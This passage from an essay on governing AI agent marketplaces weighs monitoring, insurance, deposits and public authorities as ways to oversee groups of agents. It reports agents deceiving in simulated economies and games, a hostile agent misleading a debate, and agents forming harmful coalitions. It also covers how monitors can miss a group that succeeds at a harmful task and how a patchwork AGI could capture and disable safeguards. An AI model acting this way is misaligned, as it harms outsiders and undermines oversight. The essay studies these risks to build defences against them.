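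This design fixes much of what was wrong with the logs in the oak purchase. If C hires E inside the marketplace, the operator can see the handover and can stop both agents. But the marketplace needs links to the outside world to be useful, and harm can get out through any of them. Human approval also scales poorly. If agents send out 10,000 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, about 83 people have to be checking at any moment.

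Cheaper agents could also drive out safer ones. Suppose C charges £2.20 per job because it runs safety checks, and a rival without checks charges £2. If the rival causes £5,000 of harm to outsiders once in every 10,000 jobs, the harm averages 50p per job. Buyers choose the rival because they don't pay that 50p. Charging the rival 50p per job would raise its price to £2.50, and buyers would choose C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest such charges, along with safety certificates that let careful agents ask higher prices.

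The charge is hard to set. Even after 10,000 jobs, there is a 37% chance that the rival has caused no harm yet, so the marketplace can't easily tell it from a safe agent. A combination of agents that has never worked together has no record. Still, honest agents losing out may be a serious problem. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites a simulated economy in which deceptive agents accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest ones.

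### Private business and agents outside the fence

The operator of such a marketplace would learn a lot about its members, including what the furniture company pays for oak and which suppliers it is considering. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A could prove that it has enough money for the order without showing its budget, which a sawmill might use to raise its price.

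This works for facts that somebody has decided in advance to check, which a new capability is not. The paper also calls for proofs that make it hard to link an agent's activities over time, but a monitor looking for dangerous groups needs to link them. Both may be possible if sawmills can't link A's purchases but an overseer with a legal order can. That protects the furniture company from its trading partners but not from a dishonest overseer.

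Agents can also stay outside the marketplace. *Virtual Agent Economies* notes that no single party controls how separate an agent market is from the rest of the economy. If one marketplace guards its links and ten others don't, agents can use those instead. One remedy the paper mentions is to make it illegal to do business with unregistered agents.

Such a law would not stop a hobbyist from running OpenClaw at home, and operators could move to a country without one. Like the voluntary identity schemes, it would work best where agents need something they can't easily get elsewhere. If banks and server companies dealt only with registered agents, an unregistered group would keep its members' skills but lose much of its access to banking and servers.

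### Model developers as a backstop

The main argument for asking model developers to watch is that a group of agents can leave a marketplace and keep using the same model. A developer can cut off a customer's access wherever the customer's agents are working. Casper and Mindermann describe monitoring users as part of a "know-your-customer" approach like the one banks use. They cite Anthropic's report that it detected and blocked an attempt in September 2025 to use Claude to automate cyberattacks.

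They also list ways this can fail. Malicious users can spread their work across several accounts or disguise it, and a crude filter may block security researchers doing legitimate testing. Downloadable models are a bigger gap, because their developers usually can't see or stop what other people do with them. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, a group that a developer shuts down today may be able to do the same work on its own machines within a year.

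Developers would also gain a lot of power over businesses that depend on them. A company cut off from its model by mistake might be unable to operate, and some customers build agents that compete with the developer's own. A developer that acts as a monitor should therefore at least have to give reasons for cutting off a customer and offer a quick appeal.

### Trusting nobody

Reid and colleagues advise organisations that deploy agents in open environments to treat every other agent as untrusted. The furniture company would set a written policy on which unfamiliar agents A may deal with, how much money may be at stake, what proof of identity to demand and when to withdraw. It could also restrict A to trusted infrastructure.

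There is some evidence that agents need such rules. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents played Werewolf, a game where players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. Agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another study, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate between agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

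A company can adopt this approach immediately, without anyone else's agreement and without losing the benefits. But while it protects the company from the group, it does little to protect other people from a group that includes the company's agent. The furniture company is safer if A refuses to send C confidential files, but it has no reason to find out if C extracts shipping data for smugglers.

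### Infrastructure that many bodies run

For open environments, Reid and colleagues describe "polycentric governance", in which agents voluntarily join systems run by several independent authorities. One authority might issue identities, another keep reputations, and a third look for dangerous groups of agents. Their model for the identity issuer is Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated security certificates to websites and became nearly universal. No equivalent exists for agents. A company that runs an agent platform has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be the best candidate for the role.

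Reputation is harder to provide than identity. An operator can register many agents that praise one another, and Reid and colleagues add that language models that summarise reports tend to give praise too much weight. A reputation system would have to reward people for reporting bad experiences. Even an accurate score covers only an agent's past jobs, so C could have a perfect record and still supply the capability that makes a group dangerous.

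The Singapore Consensus, which Casper and Mindermann wrote with more than 100 contributors, proposes institutions as well as technology. It suggests ways for agents to build reputations, settle disputes through mediators and make contracts. Under such a contract, C could promise not to share the price lists and would lose its fee if it did. The Consensus also proposes "Model Specification Institutions", which would give guidance on which AI behaviour is acceptable.

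These institutions would make agents more trustworthy but would be less useful against emergent capability, because every member of a group could keep its contracts and follow the guidance on acceptable behaviour while the group became dangerous. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that infrastructure for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour is less mature than infrastructure for identifying agents. They also say it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

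Marketplaces could do more if they shared warnings and blocked the same agents, but competitors that act together may break competition law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a dealer who was not a member, without telling him why. The US Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken competition law because it had given him no notice or hearing. If an alarm made ten marketplaces disconnect an operator at once, they would be treating that operator in much the same way.

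The case also suggests that marketplaces could block an agent briefly in an emergency, then give its operator the evidence and a prompt hearing. They would be safer still with a law specifying when they may act together. Sharing reports of past incidents is less risky than jointly excluding a rival, as long as the reports leave out prices and business plans. Casper and Mindermann note that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool accident data.

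### Records that show who contributed what

Whoever does the watching will need better records. Hu and colleagues argue that responsible use of agents requires "explicit provenance", meaning records that let somebody measure how much each party contributed to a harm and trace that contribution through what each party did and could have known. Under their definition, systems must also produce these records continuously, so that somebody can step in before the harm is done.

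Before a system goes into use, Hu and colleagues would require its builders to document how its parts depend on one another and to test every combination of parts that could be active together. Each party would also have to state its obligations and the limits on its power to intervene. People would have to rehearse what to do in an emergency.

This is a reasonable standard for a company that chooses its own components. In an open marketplace, almost any agents might work together, and nobody can test every possible group. Read literally, the testing requirement would ban open marketplaces. To allow them, it would have to cover only combinations that are likely or especially dangerous, and somebody would have to predict which ones those are.

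Hu and colleagues also tested whether monitors could give early warning by predicting, from the first part of a run, whether it would fail. They trained the monitors on the logs of agents doing four sets of standard tasks, including using websites. The trained monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. One version, whose scores can be explained, gave a risk score of 0.857 to runs in which the agent soon went back to the homepage and 0.038 to runs in which it typed a search that fitted the task.

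The result makes live monitoring look more practical, but these monitors learned to recognise agents that were failing at their tasks. A dangerous group may be succeeding at its task, so if A, B, C and D smuggled timber efficiently, a monitor like this could give them a low risk score.

Keeping records also costs money, which may favour large firms. A system that costs £100,000 a year adds 10p per job for a company that does a million jobs a year, but £100 per job for one that does a thousand. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust, not the cost of records, holds back the use of agents. They cite research showing that cities that put safety and transparency first adopted self-driving cars faster.

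That may be true of the market as a whole, but it doesn't help the small company with a cost of £100 per job. Tomašev and colleagues suggest scaling disclosure requirements to a company's size. This would be fairer, but poor records for one agent limit how well the whole chain can be traced. A public service that keeps records cheaply for small operators might be better than exempting them.

### Putting a price on the risk

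Insurers have an advantage over most other candidates because they lose money when things go wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers test agents, set standards, charge careless companies more and demand a detailed investigation before paying a large claim. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but his co-authors include academics and people from established insurers.

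The insurance industry isn't ready yet. Most of the risk from agents currently falls under policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses, because the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to get around this by estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose.

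Insurers are especially afraid of many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in any year. The average cost is £10 million a year. If the companies' problems are unrelated, the insurer will hardly ever pay more than £20 million in a year. If all the companies depend on one component that has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the average cost is still £10 million, but in a year when it fails, the insurer owes £1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and they count failures that emerge from groups of agents as another possible source of simultaneous claims.

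Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude the simultaneous risks that nobody can yet insure. This is prudent, but it weakens the case for insurers as monitors, since an insurer has little reason to look for a danger it won't pay for. Liability insurance also covers only what the customer legally owes. If no operator is liable for what a group of agents did, the operators' insurers owe the victims nothing. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues look to government guarantees, bonds that share the cost with investors, and a fund that the leading AI developers would own together.

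Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how customers use AI and whether their safeguards stay on. This could work quite well for a single company. But an insurer could monitor a whole group only by insuring most of its members or sharing data with rivals, which raises the same privacy and competition problems as before.

A deposit is simpler, because the operator hands over the money before anything goes wrong. It has to be large if the overseer misses most offences. Suppose D's operator could gain £5,000 by cheating and has a 20% chance of losing its deposit if it does. The deposit must be more than £25,000 for cheating to lose money on average. If the overseer also wrongly takes the deposit on one honest job in 1,000, honest operators lose an average of £25 per job, which may be more than D earns for ranking sawmills.

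Deposits work best against deliberate cheating on high-value jobs. If agents cause harm in a combination that no operator could have foreseen, nobody has been malicious or negligent, so everyone gets their deposit back. An insurance pool that pays victims regardless of fault would help them more, but every member would have to contribute, including the careful ones.

### A public authority, and who controls it

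A public authority can compel companies that would never cooperate voluntarily, and it doesn't lose customers when it acts. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies, staffed by trained and certified people, with the power to monitor agent markets, investigate incidents and intervene. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes letting regulators punish operators and revoke their agents' credentials. Revoking an agent's credentials can be faster than finding the machine it runs on.

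An authority would see very little unless operators kept compatible records and it had a legal right to demand them quickly. Tomašev and colleagues mention one way to add expertise: licensed private auditors and insurers would compete to supervise companies while the government set the goals. The danger is that companies would hire the most lenient supervisor, so the government would have to check the supervisors too.

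Central power also attracts people who want to misuse it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests, or even a patchwork AGI, could capture the infrastructure and turn off the safeguards or weaponize them. Whoever captured it might halt rivals' agents while letting allies' agents keep running. Some power is already concentrated in private hands, since eight companies have seats on the board of the foundation that looks after MCP and A2A.

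*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes that separate bodies set the rules for a job, carry it out and judge the result, and that no overseer belong to the institution it oversees. Dividing power this way is a sound principle with a long history in government. But the working paper comes from the NetX Foundation, and its design runs on NetX's own blockchain and digital token, so someone would also have to oversee NetX.

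Dividing power slows emergency action. If three bodies must all approve a halt, and each has an independent 90% chance of acting in time, about 27% of necessary halts will come too late. But if any one of them can order a halt alone, a single captured body can do a lot of damage. A sensible compromise would let any one body order a short, limited pause and require a majority to extend it, with published reasons and a right of appeal.

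These bodies could work alongside the other candidates. Beheshti and colleagues argue that governance must work at every level, from the single agent to the whole ecosystem. On that view, a deploying organisation would limit its own agent, a marketplace would watch its platform and a public authority would handle whatever crosses between them. They still list detecting harmful, unintended coalitions of agents as a research task, so the authority would start without a proven way to do the hardest part of its job.

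### Is it too early?

There is a good case for waiting. Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents deliberately and that open deployments are still small. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is meant for a future, large-scale web of agents. Rules written now could also go out of date quickly. A rule from early 2026 requiring monitors to group an agent's calls by MCP session would have stopped working in July, when the protocol dropped sessions.

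*Virtual Agent Economies* argues that a vast agent market with few barriers to the rest of the economy will arise by accident unless people choose otherwise. This default is getting harder to change, because many parties must agree to change it, and agreement will probably be harder to reach once their businesses depend on the default.

Suppose a scheme costs £1 million to build now and £10 million to add later. Building now is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the scheme is above 10%. If there is also a 50% chance that the early version will be useless and need replacing at the later price, the threshold rises to 20%. Building early therefore makes most sense for parts that are cheap and unlikely to become obsolete, such as shared job identifiers, registration of owners, incident reports and legal protection for operators that pause in good faith.

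The more expensive parts, such as separate currencies and compulsory deposits, need trials first. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small, supervised pilots in which companies, researchers and regulators work together, for example to manage a university's energy use, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water.
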